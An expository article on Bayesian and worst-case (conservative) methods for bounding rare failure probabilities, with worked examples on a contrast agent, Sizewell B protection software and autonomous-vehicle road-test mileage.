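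In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) compared several default priors for radiation detectors that register no counts and preferred another, a maximum-entropy prior, which is the most spread-out distribution that satisfies a stated constraint. In *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue that nobody can rigorously define "noninformative", and that a default can work well for one result and badly for another from the same test. Their example has 75 trials. If 40 succeed, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both estimate the failure probability at about 0.47, so the analyst does not have to think about which to use. If all 75 succeed, the estimates are 0.013 and 0.0066, and the choice matters.

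### A fully stated prior for the contrast agent

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior here on the assessor's own beliefs instead of using a default. The probability of a serious reaction is a single, easily understood quantity, and they have found it fairly easy to get people to estimate a mean and a high percentile for such a quantity. For the contrast agent, they suppose that the assessor sets the prior mean at 0.0015, the old agent's risk, and is 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.0075, five times the old agent's.

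A Beta prior has two parameters, so two judgments can determine it. The fitted prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96), equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients it becomes Beta(0.042, 194.96). The chance that the next patient reacts is then 0.022%, and the 95% bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. Winkler and colleagues also kept the prior mean at 0.0015 and varied the prior's weight from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients. The bound varied considerably but never rose above 0.4%.

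The assessor made two statements, but a fitted curve gives a probability to every range of q, so it implies probabilities that nobody stated. For a small value x, the prior probability that q is below x is approximately 1.18 × x^0.042, which hardly falls as x decreases because the exponent is so small. The curve therefore implies a 66% chance, before any patient has received the new agent, that its risk is below one in a million, which would make it more than 1,500 times safer than the old one. It also implies a 49% chance that the risk is below one in a billion.

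The two statements do not determine a single Beta prior. For the contrast agent, Beta(0.224, 149.1) also satisfies both. Kerman applied a similar method to a study in which two of 1,400 patients given a placebo had an adverse event, and found two quite different Beta priors with the required mean and percentile.

| | Beta(0.042, 27.96) | Beta(0.224, 149.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 0.15% | 0.15% |
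| Prior 95th percentile | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Prior chance that the new agent is safer than the old | 89% | 75% |
| Prior chance that q is below one in a million | 66% | 15% |
| Prior chance that q is below one in a billion | 49% | 3% |
| 95% bound after 167 patients | 0.11% | 0.35% |
| Chance that the next patient reacts | 0.022% | 0.071% |

The columns agree in the first two rows, which contain everything the assessor said. They differ in every row below, and the bound differs by a factor of three. We cannot use the patient data to choose between the columns, because the data hardly distinguish one very small risk from another. After the report, the probability of a risk below one in a million rises from 66% to 71% under the first curve, and from 15% to 18% under the second.

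### Unwitting optimism

The bound of 0.11% is an example of unwitting optimism, a favourable conclusion that depends on features of the prior the assessor never meant to assert. One can check for it by changing such a feature, keeping every statement the assessor did make, and seeing whether the conclusion becomes less favourable. Here, replacing one curve with the other keeps both statements and triples the bound.

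An optimistic prior can be deliberate. A chemist might have grounds for thinking that the new agent lacks the component that triggers the reaction, and so believe there is a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million. The first curve would then be a fair summary of that belief, and a regulator could ask to see the chemistry. Some unintended features of a prior also don't matter. A symmetric default puts half its probability on the agent harming most patients, which the assessor did not mean to assert, but the clean record removes that half of the prior and no favourable conclusion depends on it.

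Default priors can also make a bound optimistic without the assessor realizing it. The Jeffreys bound is lower than the uniform one because the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on very small failure probabilities. A regulator who adopts that prior for its independence of scale may have no opinion about such small probabilities. The uniform prior is usually too pessimistic instead. Its bound of 1.77% for the contrast agent is high partly because the prior gave a probability near 1 to the new agent being worse than the old one, which no radiologist believed. The bound would be optimistic only for an assessor who really put even less weight near zero than the uniform prior does.

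Asking the assessor more questions can reduce the problem, but the questions that matter most are the hardest to answer. Few doctors could say whether the chance of a risk below one in a million is 66% or 15%, and an answer given under pressure would be no better than the fitted curve. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) reduces the expert's task to judging whether certain borderline priors are plausible. An analyst could also keep the two statements the assessor was willing to make and drop the Beta curve, which was only a convenience. Other shapes that satisfy both statements give bounds higher than 0.35%.

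## What can be claimed from a prior that is only partly stated?

Priors other than the two Beta curves also satisfy the assessor's statements about the contrast agent, a mean risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance of a risk below 0.75%. One of them puts 80% of its probability on no risk at all, 15% just below 0.75% and 5% just above. After the 167 patients without a reaction, it leaves a 6.6% chance that the risk is about 0.75%, so the 95% bound is 0.75%. This is the highest bound that any prior fitting the two statements can give, and it is more than twice the higher of the two Beta bounds.

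Conservative Bayesian inference reports this least favourable result, which is not always more cautious than the result from a default prior. Here the conservative bound is 0.75%, less than half the uniform prior's bound of 1.77%.

### Two statements about a system

For a claim that the failure probability q is at most b, Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for two statements:

- q is at most ε with probability θ
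- q is certainly not below ℓ

The goal ε is the developers' target failure probability, which for a vehicle might be a hundredth of a human driver's rate. The prior confidence θ is the probability, before testing, that the system meets the goal. An assessor might base θ on how often similar projects met their goals.

The floor ℓ is the lowest failure probability the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues suggest 10^(−15) fatalities per mile for a vehicle, because a tyre or engine can fail on a highway even if the control software is perfect. They set ε above ℓ because no record of past projects could distinguish software without faults from software whose faults almost never cause a failure.

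Infinitely many priors fit these statements. An assessor who is 90% sure that q is at most 0.0001 has not said how the 90% is spread over values up to 0.0001, or how the other 10% is spread over values above it. The posterior confidence in the claim depends on how these gaps are filled.

### Finding the lowest confidence

Zhao and colleagues prove that, when b is above ε, the lowest confidence comes from a prior that puts probability θ on one value of q between ℓ and ε and probability 1 − θ on one value above b. In the proof, they start from any prior that fits the statements and make it less favourable in three stages.

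The possible values of q can be divided into three ranges, from ℓ to ε, from ε to b, and from b to 1. The prior gives the lowest range probability θ, the middle one some probability β, and the top one the rest. Within each range, the confidence depends only on the average chance of the test result. Because that chance varies smoothly with q, some value of q in the range has exactly the average chance. Moving all of the range's probability to that value leaves the confidence unchanged, so a prior on three points can replace the original.

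Values in the middle range satisfy the claim because they are no higher than b, but the assessor never said that this range has any probability. Moving the probability β from the middle point to the top one shifts it from the claim to the doubt. Confidence in the claim is therefore lowest when β is zero, which leaves a prior with two points.

**The worst places.** The analyst can still move the two remaining points within their ranges. The confidence falls if the test result becomes less likely at the lower point or more likely at the upper one. After n trials without a failure, the chance of the result is (1 − q)^n, which falls as q rises. The lower point therefore moves up to ε, and the upper point moves down towards b. It cannot reach b, because a system with q exactly equal to b satisfies the claim, so the lowest confidence is a limit that real priors can approach as closely as one likes:

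confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The floor ℓ does not appear in this formula. It matters only if the test produced failures, because the lower point may then move down to ℓ.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor had been 90% sure that the Sizewell B protection software met its original requirement of 0.0001 and wanted to claim the revised figure of 0.001 with 95% confidence. The 90% is only an illustration, since it was never clear how confident anyone was in 0.0001, as Bishop and colleagues point out.

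Here ε = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and θ = 0.9. The worst-case prior is equivalent to drawing the software at random from 1,000 systems, of which 900 have q = 0.0001 and 100 have q just above 0.001. The table shows what happens if each system faces 830 demands.

| Failure probability | Systems before the test | Chance of passing 830 demands | Systems that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 900 | 92.0% | 828 |
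| just above 0.001 | 100 | 43.6% | 44 |

Of the 872 systems that pass, 828 meet the claim, which is 95%.

The number 830 comes from working with odds. Before the test, the odds that the claim is true are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.11. Each demand without a failure multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − b), which is about 1.0009. In general, the number of trials needed for confidence c is

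n = ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]

For small failure probabilities, the denominator is about b − ε. In the example, the numerator is ln 2.11, or 0.747, and the denominator is about 0.0009, so the claim requires about 830 demands. The classical method needs 2,995 for the same claim at the same confidence.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same figures for vehicles with modest safety targets, such as those that inspect offshore rigs. For cars on public roads, which have far stricter targets, the same formula gives tens or hundreds of millions of miles.

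### Why the doubt sits just above the claim

The assessor in the example has 10% doubt that the software meets 0.0001. Before testing, confidence in the claim is 90% wherever that 10% lies above 0.001. After 830 demands without a failure, that confidence depends heavily on where the 10% lies.

| Location of the 10% | Chance of passing 830 demands | Confidence that q is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
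| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.997% |
| 0.005 | 1.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.002 | 19% | 97.8% |
| just above 0.001 | 44% | 95.0% |

A short test is enough to rule out software that fails once in a hundred demands, but software that fails slightly more often than once in a thousand will often pass it. The worst case therefore puts all the doubt on the unacceptable systems that are hardest to tell from acceptable ones. The location of the other 90% of the prior probability has much less effect, since moving it from a failure probability of 0.0001 to zero would raise the final confidence only from 95.0% to 95.4%.

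An assessor could instead express ignorance by spreading the 10% evenly over all values from 0.001 to 1. Two demands without a failure would then be enough for 96% confidence. The even spread places 99% of the doubt above 0.01, which amounts to a strong belief that bad software fails often and will be found out quickly. Few assessors would knowingly base a reactor's safety case on that belief. The fitted Beta curves produced the same kind of unwitting optimism. The worst-case prior removes it but requires 828 more demands.

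### The limits of testing

However long the test, it cannot support a bound on q below the goal. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that q is at most 0.00005, half the goal. The statements allow a prior with 90% of its probability between 0.00005 and 0.0001 and the other 10% above that. Such a prior gives the claim zero probability, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. After a million demands without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the claim would still be zero, although the uniform prior would give a 95% bound of 0.000003.

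A claim just above the goal is possible but requires many trials, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the gap between b and ε. The table shows the number of trials needed for 95% confidence when ε = 0.0001, rounded to three figures.

| Claimed bound b | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,710 | 3,270 | 830 |
| 0.0005 | 12,900 | 7,360 | 1,870 |
| 0.0002 | 51,400 | 29,400 | 7,470 |
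| 0.00011 | 514,000 | 294,000 | 74,700 |

As b approaches ε, the two points of the worst-case prior move together, and a system at one point becomes almost as likely to pass as a system at the other. At b = ε the two are equally likely to pass, so the confidence stays at θ however many tests the system passes.

If θ is at least c, the formula gives zero or a negative number of trials, and no testing is needed, because someone who is 95% sure that q is at most 0.0001 must be at least 95% sure that it is at most 0.001. As θ approaches c, a small change in the assessor's judgement can replace a lot of testing. Raising θ from 0.90 to 0.94 in the example cuts the test from 830 demands to 215. When θ is small, changing it has a milder effect. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of demands from about 8,400 to about 10,900.

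An assessor who states no prior confidence that the failure probability is at or below b can claim none after testing. All the prior probability could lie just above b, and no test result could move it.

Zhao and colleagues regard the ceiling at ε as a strength, because the method gives no more than the stated beliefs justify. Bishop and colleagues met the same ceiling in an earlier version of the method and thought it too conservative. They thought most experts who saw a long enough run without a failure would come to believe that q was below any given figure, however small. An expert who declines to describe the range below ε in detail would probably still agree that every part of it has some probability.

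Both papers suggest the same remedy, a further statement about smaller values. Suppose the assessor adds that there is a 10% chance that q is at most 0.00001. About 126,000 demands without a failure then give 95% confidence that q is at most 0.00005, and the ceiling drops to 0.00001. Bishop and colleagues doubt that this will often help, because experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of a distribution.

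### Whose belief is the worst-case prior?

The assessor's beliefs are the two statements. The two-point prior, which allows only a failure probability of 0.0001 or one just above 0.001, is the least favourable reading of them, and the analyst uses it only to find out how low the confidence could be. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that such a prior does not represent the assessor's beliefs as such. The prior also depends on the claim. If the regulator asks about 0.002 instead of 0.001, the probability placed just above 0.001 moves to just above 0.002.

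Salako and Muhammad also show that as an assessor states the probabilities of more and narrower ranges, the worst-case chance of surviving future demands approaches the value that an ordinary Bayesian calculation with the complete prior would give. A worst-case bound approaches its complete-prior value in the same way.

Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99.0% confidence that q is at most 0.001. If an assessor who holds this prior states only one fact about it, that q has a 0.05% chance of being at most 0.0005, the worst-case confidence is 0.5%. If they instead state the probability of every range of width 0.001, the worst-case confidence is 50%. It is 91% with ranges of width 0.0005 and 98.4% with ranges of width 0.0001.

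Stating only part of a default prior can greatly increase the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim. Salako and Muhammad found that, under the uniform prior, a 99% chance of passing the next 46 demands requires 4,602 demands without a failure. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001, the number rose to 46,861. The uniform prior gives tiny probabilities to the small values that matter, so a few statements taken from it offer very little support. Conservative Bayesian inference suits an assessor who has strong evidence, such as a good record on similar projects, for one or two statements about the failure probability.

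### Origins in robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians worked with sets of priors long before safety engineers did. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors* (Sivaganesan, 1993) credits I. J. Good with the idea that vague prior information calls for a class of priors instead of one, and James Berger with reviving it in 1984. The field became known as robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

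One way to define the class of priors is to start from a complete prior and allow for some error in it. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, mix the assessor's prior with a small share ε of some other distribution. Here ε is the amount of error allowed, not a target failure probability.

In an example from Sivaganesan, five electronic components ran for a combined 6,500 hours, and the question was whether their mean life exceeded 800 hours. With a 10% error allowed in the prior, the posterior probability that it did lay between 0.91 and 0.96. The range is narrow because the example allowed only priors with a single peak in a fixed place, which excludes most of the shapes that cause problems for a safety claim. Moreno, Martinez and Cano, in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, argue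 that an assessor is usually less sure of a prior's tails than of its body. Confidence in a claim about rare failures depends heavily on the upper tail.

The other way is to fix the probabilities of a few ranges and leave everything else open, as Zhao and colleagues do. Sivaganesan writes that Berliner and Goel first studied this class of priors in 1986 and looked for the range of the posterior probability of certain intervals, which is very close to the problem of finding a bound. Elías Moreno and Juan Antonio Cano worked on the class soon afterwards. The first stage of the proof replaces each range with one point, and Salako and Muhammad compare their general version of this stage to a theorem Moreno and Cano published in 1991.

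Bishop and colleagues applied the approach to software claims in 2011, partly because of the licensing of Sizewell B. They report that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that the experts were reasonably confident of 0.0001, so a claim of 0.001 was cautious enough to treat as the true value. They asked whether such an argument could ever be sound. For an expert who states a single claim and a confidence in it, they found that the worst-case prior again has two points. They were calculating the chance that the next demand fails, for which the prior places the doubt at a different value. Zhao and colleagues later applied the method to bounds and to tests with failures, since autonomous vehicles sometimes crash.

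Salako and Muhammad distinguish this conservative use of worst cases from the older, robust one. A robust analyst calculates the lowest and highest answers the possible priors allow, and treats a narrow gap between them as a sign that the choice of prior hardly matters. In the example of 830 demands, the answers range from 95% to 100%. The upper end is 100% because the 10% of doubt about the goal could lie entirely between failure probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001, where it would not weaken the claim. A conservative assessor ignores the upper end and asks only whether 95% is good enough.

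## How far apart are the bounds on the same evidence?

A worst-case calculation can require more or less testing than a default prior, depending on what the assessor believed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues show how large the difference can be by applying several methods to one claim about an autonomous vehicle that has driven without causing a death. The claim, which must be supported with 95% confidence, is that the vehicle has at most 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, the rate of human drivers in the United States in 2013.

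The developers aim for a vehicle a hundred times safer than a human driver. The claimed bound b is 1.09 × 10^(−8) per mile and the goal ε is 1.09 × 10^(−10) per mile. Zhao and colleagues consider one assessor who is 90% sure before road testing that the vehicle meets the goal (θ = 0.9) and another who is only 10% sure (θ = 0.1).

### Miles needed for 95% confidence

The uniform prior requires 275 million miles, one mile fewer than the RAND study's classical figure. The Jeffreys prior gives a 95% bound of 1.92/n, so reaching a bound of b requires 1.92/b miles, or 176 million.

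The worst-case method starts from the assessor's prior odds. At θ = 0.9, driving without a fatality has to multiply these odds by 2.11, the same factor as in the Sizewell B example. Each such mile adds b − ε, or 1.079 × 10^(−8), to the logarithm of the odds, so the claim requires 69 million miles. At θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to reach 19 to 1, a factor of 171. The logarithm of 171 is 5.14, so the claim requires 476 million miles.

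The table adds the same calculations for 99% confidence.

| Method | Miles for 95% confidence | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, θ = 0.9 | 69 million | 222 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million | 304 million |
| Uniform prior, and classical | 275 million | 422 million |
| Worst case, θ = 0.1 | 476 million | 629 million |

The largest mileage requirement is seven times the smallest at 95% confidence, but less than three times at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% adds between 128 million and 153 million miles under every method. The methods therefore differ mostly in how many miles they in effect credit to the vehicle before the test, and that credit matters less in a longer test.

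The widest gap in the table is between two assessors who both use the worst-case method but have different prior confidence that the goal is met. The bounds from the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by a factor of only 1.6. Someone who has chosen the worst-case method therefore still has to decide how confident to be in the goal, and that decision affects the bound most.

### The same record under each method

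Suppose the vehicle has driven 275 million miles without a fatality. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A vehicle slightly worse than a human driver would have a 5.0% chance of causing none, and a vehicle that met the goal would have a 97% chance. The record is thus 19.4 times as probable for the vehicle that meets the goal as for the one slightly worse than a human driver.

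For the assessor with θ = 0.9, the odds rise from 9:1 to about 175:1, which is 99.4% confidence. For the assessor with θ = 0.1, they rise from 1:9 to 2.16:1, which is 68% confidence. Under the Jeffreys prior, the confidence is 98.6%, the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies within √(2 × 3.00) = 2.45 standard deviations of its mean.

| Method | Confidence that the vehicle is as safe as human drivers | 95% bound, in fatalities per 100 million miles |
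|---|---|---|
| Worst case, θ = 0.9 | 99.4% | 0.28 |
| Jeffreys prior | 98.6% | 0.70 |
| Uniform prior | 95.0% | 1.09 |
| Worst case, θ = 0.1 | 68% | 1.88 |

The bounds differ by a factor of almost seven, but the remaining doubt varies more than fiftyfold, from 0.6% for the assessor with θ = 0.9 to 32% for the one with θ = 0.1.

The worst-case confidences are minimums, so an assessor who started at 10% might reach well over 68% after spelling out the rest of their beliefs.

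### How far vehicles have driven

When Zhao and colleagues published their comparison in 2020, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. It now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and in September 2026 it reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through the end of June, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. At that pace, its fleet takes about a year to drive the difference between the mileage required under the uniform prior and the mileage required by the assessor with θ = 0.1.

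The total is close to 275 million miles, but it cannot simply replace n in the formulas because it is not a count of fatality-free miles. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category and does not report fatal crashes separately, because it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures up to March 2026 imply about three crashes in that category, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers in the same areas.

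Waymo's reason for not reporting fatalities separately is consistent with the arithmetic above. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would average 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, and would have none about 9% of the time. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could not have shown with 95% classical confidence that its fatality rate was below the human rate.

Two other differences would remain even if the record contained no deaths. Waymo pools miles from many software and hardware releases, while the formulas assume one unchanging vehicle. The company also advises against comparing its vehicles with a national average, such as the 1.09 in the claim, because crash rates vary widely by location.

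The miles also come from a taxi service that already carries passengers, so they can support or undermine the decision to deploy only after it has been made. The short distance required at θ = 0.9 is attractive for a claim made before deployment, which is why it matters how strong the prior confidence must be before the worst-case method has any advantage.

### The break-even prior confidence

For each default prior, there is a value of θ at which the worst-case method requires the same number of miles as that prior. The uniform prior requires 275 million miles, over which the odds grow by a factor of 19.4. To reach 19 to 1, the odds must start at 19/19.4, or 0.98 to 1, which corresponds to θ = 0.49.

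For the Jeffreys prior, the distance is 176 million miles. A vehicle just worse than a human driver has a 14.6% chance of driving that far without a fatality, and a vehicle at the goal has a 98.1% chance. The ratio is 6.70, so the prior odds must be 19/6.70, or 2.84 to 1, which makes θ 0.74.

An assessor whose prior confidence in the goal is above 74% can therefore make the claim after fewer miles with the worst-case method than with any other method compared here. Between 49% and 74%, the worst-case method requires fewer miles than the uniform prior but more than the Jeffreys prior. Below 49%, it requires the most miles.

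At 99% confidence, these thresholds are 0.51 for the uniform prior and 0.79 for the Jeffreys prior. They rise further when the claimed bound is closer to the goal, as the table shows for 95% confidence.

| Claimed bound | θ that matches the uniform prior | θ that matches the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the goal | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 times the goal | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Twice the goal | 0.81 | 0.88 |

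Zhao and colleagues note that the worst-case method always requires far more miles than the RAND method when the claimed bound is close enough to the goal. At θ = 0.9, that means a claimed bound less than 1.33 times the goal. For example, if the goal is a vehicle 100 times safer than a human driver, showing that it is 80 times safer would take more miles under the worst-case method than under the RAND method.

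The level of the goal matters much less when it is far below the claim. If the assessor were 90% sure only of a tenfold improvement over a human driver, supporting the claim of human-level safety would take 76 million miles instead of 69 million. Anyone who is 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement is also likely to be more than 90% sure of a tenfold one. If confidence in the tenfold improvement were 93%, the requirement would fall to 36 million miles. An assessor may therefore need fewer miles with a modest goal held with high confidence than with an ambitious goal held with less.

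### How the uniform prior reaches 95%

The break-even value for the uniform prior is surprising because, before any driving, this prior gives the claim a probability of only 1.09 × 10^(−8), or one in 92 million. After 275 million miles, it gives the same confidence in the claim as the worst-case calculation for an assessor who was initially 49% sure that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than the claim requires. The table shows how the confidence grows under each method.

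| Miles without a fatality | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Worst case, θ = 0.9 | Worst case, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001% | 0.007% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 11.7% | 90.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 million | 10.3% | 35.9% | 90.9% | 11.0% |
| 100 million | 66% | 86% | 96% | 25% |
| 275 million | 95.0% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 68% |

Over the first million miles, confidence under the uniform prior increases by a factor of a million, while the confidence of the assessor with θ = 0.9 rises by a tenth of a percentage point. After about 11 million miles, confidence under the uniform prior is higher than that of the assessor with θ = 0.1.

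The uniform prior spreads probability evenly over failure probabilities from 0 to 1, so it gives 99% probability to vehicles that would kill someone at least once every hundred miles on average. A short drive without a fatality rules those vehicles out, and after 2,750 miles the uniform prior already gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one death per thousand miles. Each further tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times the total distance, so the vehicle reaches 95% confidence of being within ten times the human rate at 27.5 million miles. Lowering the bound from there to the human rate takes the remaining 90% of the driving.

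The worst-case prior puts its doubt on vehicles just worse than a human driver, and such a vehicle would have a one in twenty chance of completing 275 million miles without a fatality. Under the uniform prior, the average chance across all vehicles worse than a human driver is about one in 5.5 billion. The same miles therefore multiply the odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver by 19.4 under the worst-case prior and by about 1.7 billion under the uniform prior.

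The 49% figure also has an explanation. After n miles, the part of the uniform prior that violates the claim contributes as much to the posterior as a prior probability of 1/n placed exactly at the claimed bound. The part that satisfies the claim contributes as much as a prior probability of 0.95/n placed at zero. These two probabilities are nearly equal, so in a long test the uniform prior acts much like a prior with even odds between a perfect vehicle and one just bad enough to break the claim.

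The prior probability of a claim is a poor guide to how cautious a prior is. The Jeffreys prior gives the claim a probability of one in 15,000, about 6,000 times higher than under the uniform prior, and requires 64% as many miles as the uniform prior does. But an assessor who starts at 10% needs more miles than either prior requires.

The uniform prior requires a moderate number of miles because it assumes that a bad vehicle probably has a very high failure probability. To see how much this assumption contributes, an assessor can keep only θ, the prior probability that the vehicle meets the goal, and take the worst case over all priors with that θ. For the uniform prior, θ is 1.09 × 10^(−10), and the worst case requires 2.4 billion miles, almost nine times as many as the complete prior. For the Jeffreys prior, θ is about 0.0007%, and the requirement rises from 176 million miles to 1.4 billion.

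### The uniform prior reduced to three probabilities

Salako and Muhammad did a more detailed version of this exercise for claims about passing future demands. They examined the 99% chance of passing the next 46, which took 46,861 failure-free demands instead of 4,602, as well as a 90.2% chance of passing the next 500 and an 82.2% chance of passing the next 1,000. Under the complete uniform prior, all three claims take 4,602 failure-free demands.

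They also varied the three ranges whose probabilities they kept, leaving the first boundary at 0.000001 and setting the second at 0.0001, 0.00002 or 0.00001. The table gives the number of failure-free demands needed for each claim.

| Claim | Complete uniform prior | Second boundary at 0.0001 | At 0.00002 | At 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% chance of passing the next 46 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
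| 90.2% chance of passing the next 500 | 4,602 | 49,322 | 41,140 | 42,247 |
| 82.2% chance of passing the next 1,000 | 4,602 | 51,882 | 43,119 | 44,174 |

The requirement rises by a factor of between 8.5 and 11.3. (In discussing the smallest entry, Salako and Muhammad write 39,394 where their table has 39,294. Recalculation supports the table.)

The entry of 46,861 is large because the worst-case prior fills in the missing detail differently from the uniform prior. The uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability above 0.0001, nearly all of it at values where a failure would be likely within a few hundred demands. The worst-case prior puts the whole 99.99% at a single failure probability of about 0.00024. Software with that failure probability has a 1.1% chance of failing at least once in the next 46 demands, slightly more than the 0.99% that the claim allows. It would also pass 4,602 demands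 about a third of the time, so a test of that length could not rule it out. Its chance of passing 46,861 demands is about one in 68,000, which is small enough to outweigh its 99.99% share of the prior.

The requirement falls as the second boundary drops from 0.0001 to 0.00002, then rises a little as the boundary drops to 0.00001. A lower boundary means that software in the middle range is better, but it also gives that range less probability.

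Salako and Muhammad extended the comparison to tests in which the software fails. They assume that repairing the fault behind a failure leaves the software no better than before. The table gives the total number of test demands, including failed ones, needed for a 99.0% chance of passing the next 46 demands.

| Failures in the test | Complete uniform prior | Second boundary at 0.0001 | At 0.00002 | At 0.00001 |
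|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 59,357 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 82,957 | 86,230 |
| 3 | 18,481 | 99,569 | 106,864 | 110,175 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 | 130,966 | 134,304 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 | 155,205 | 158,562 |
| 6 | 32,360 | 172,105 | 179,545 | 182,916 |
| 7 | 36,986 | 196,495 | 203,961 | 207,343 |
| 8 | 41,612 | 220,951 | 228,438 | 231,829 |
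| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 252,964 | 256,362 |

Once there has been a failure, the worst-case totals are between five and seven times those under the uniform prior, and the ratio settles at a little over five. The pattern is the same for the longer-range claims. With nine failures, claiming an 82.2% chance of passing the next 1,000 demands requires 50,372 demands under the uniform prior and between 265,283 and 277,273 in the worst case. Failures narrow the gap between the methods, but Salako and Muhammad's numerical estimates suggest that a gap remains however many failures there are.

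Under the worst-case prior, if the second boundary lies above about 0.0002, a single failure makes each of the three claims impossible to support, however many demands the software passes afterwards. Salako and Muhammad left such boundaries out of their comparison. The complete uniform prior never makes a claim impossible to support, because it gives some probability to every range of q, however small.

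## What happens to each bound after a failure?

A failure raises the bound under every prior, but by very different amounts. One failure roughly doubles the Jeffreys bound and raises the uniform bound by about 60%. Under a worst-case prior, one failure can multiply the testing needed to support a claim by more than twenty, or make the claim impossible to support.

### Bounds from the default priors

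After k failures in n trials, the uniform prior becomes Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) and the Jeffreys prior becomes Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2). In a long test, the uniform 95% bound is again nearly the classical one, which is the failure probability at which a system would have a 5% chance of failing k times or fewer. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−x)(1 + x), where x is the number of failures expected in n trials at the bound. This equals 5% at x = 4.74, so the uniform bound after one failure is 4.74/n. The Jeffreys bound is 3.91/n.

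| Failures in n trials | Uniform 95% bound | Jeffreys 95% bound | Jeffreys as a share of uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.92/n | 64% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 3.91/n | 82% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 5.54/n | 88% |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 9.84/n | 94% |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 16.34/n | 96% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by half an imaginary failure, which changes the bound a great deal when there are no real failures but very little when there are ten. The Jeffreys bound also becomes more reliable after a failure. It is wrong 14.7% of the time for a system slightly worse than the zero-failure bound, and 9.9% of the time for one slightly worse than the one-failure bound, which is still about twice the nominal 5%.

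### How much more testing a failure costs

Littlewood and Wright used the uniform prior to work out how much more testing a reactor's protection software needs after a failure before one can claim with 99% confidence that q is at most 0.001.

| Failures so far | Total demands required | Added by the latest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | |
| 1 | 6,635 | 2,033 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 1,767 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 1,639 |
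| 9 | 18,778 | 1,381 |

The posterior depends only on the numbers of demands and failures, not on when the failures occur. The total required with one failure is therefore always 6,635 demands, so an earlier failure leaves more still to run. Software that fails on the first demand must pass 6,634 more, compared with 5,635 after a failure on demand 1,000 and 2,033 after a failure on demand 4,602.

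The table also covers repeated failures. Software that fails on demand 1,200 needs 5,435 more failure-free demands (the paper prints 5,335, a subtraction error). If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it has completed 3,700 of the 8,402 demands needed with two failures, so the third test is 4,702 demands long.

At the reactor, the engineers ran the demands in batches for convenience, one type of event at a time. Because the demands were not in random order, the engineers could not stop at the first failure and had to finish all 4,602 before counting. One failure in the first test would lead to a second test of 2,033 demands, and one failure in the second would lead to a third test of 1,767.

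### Why starting again is not always cautious

The regulator had proposed a simpler rule. After a repair, the software would count as new and have to pass the original test from the beginning. The rule gives no credit for the demands passed before the failure, but it also doesn't count the failure against the software.

Suppose the software fails on demand 1,000 and then passes a fresh run of 4,602. One failure in 5,602 demands gives 97.6% confidence under the uniform prior, instead of the required 99%. If the failure came on the first demand, the confidence is 94.4%. The fresh run is too short if the failure comes before demand 2,033, and longer than the table requires if it comes later.

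A manufacturer could also exploit the rule by repeating the test until the software passed, without repairing it. Software with q just above 0.001 would pass about one attempt in a hundred, and would take about 99,000 demands on average to reach a clean run of 4,602.

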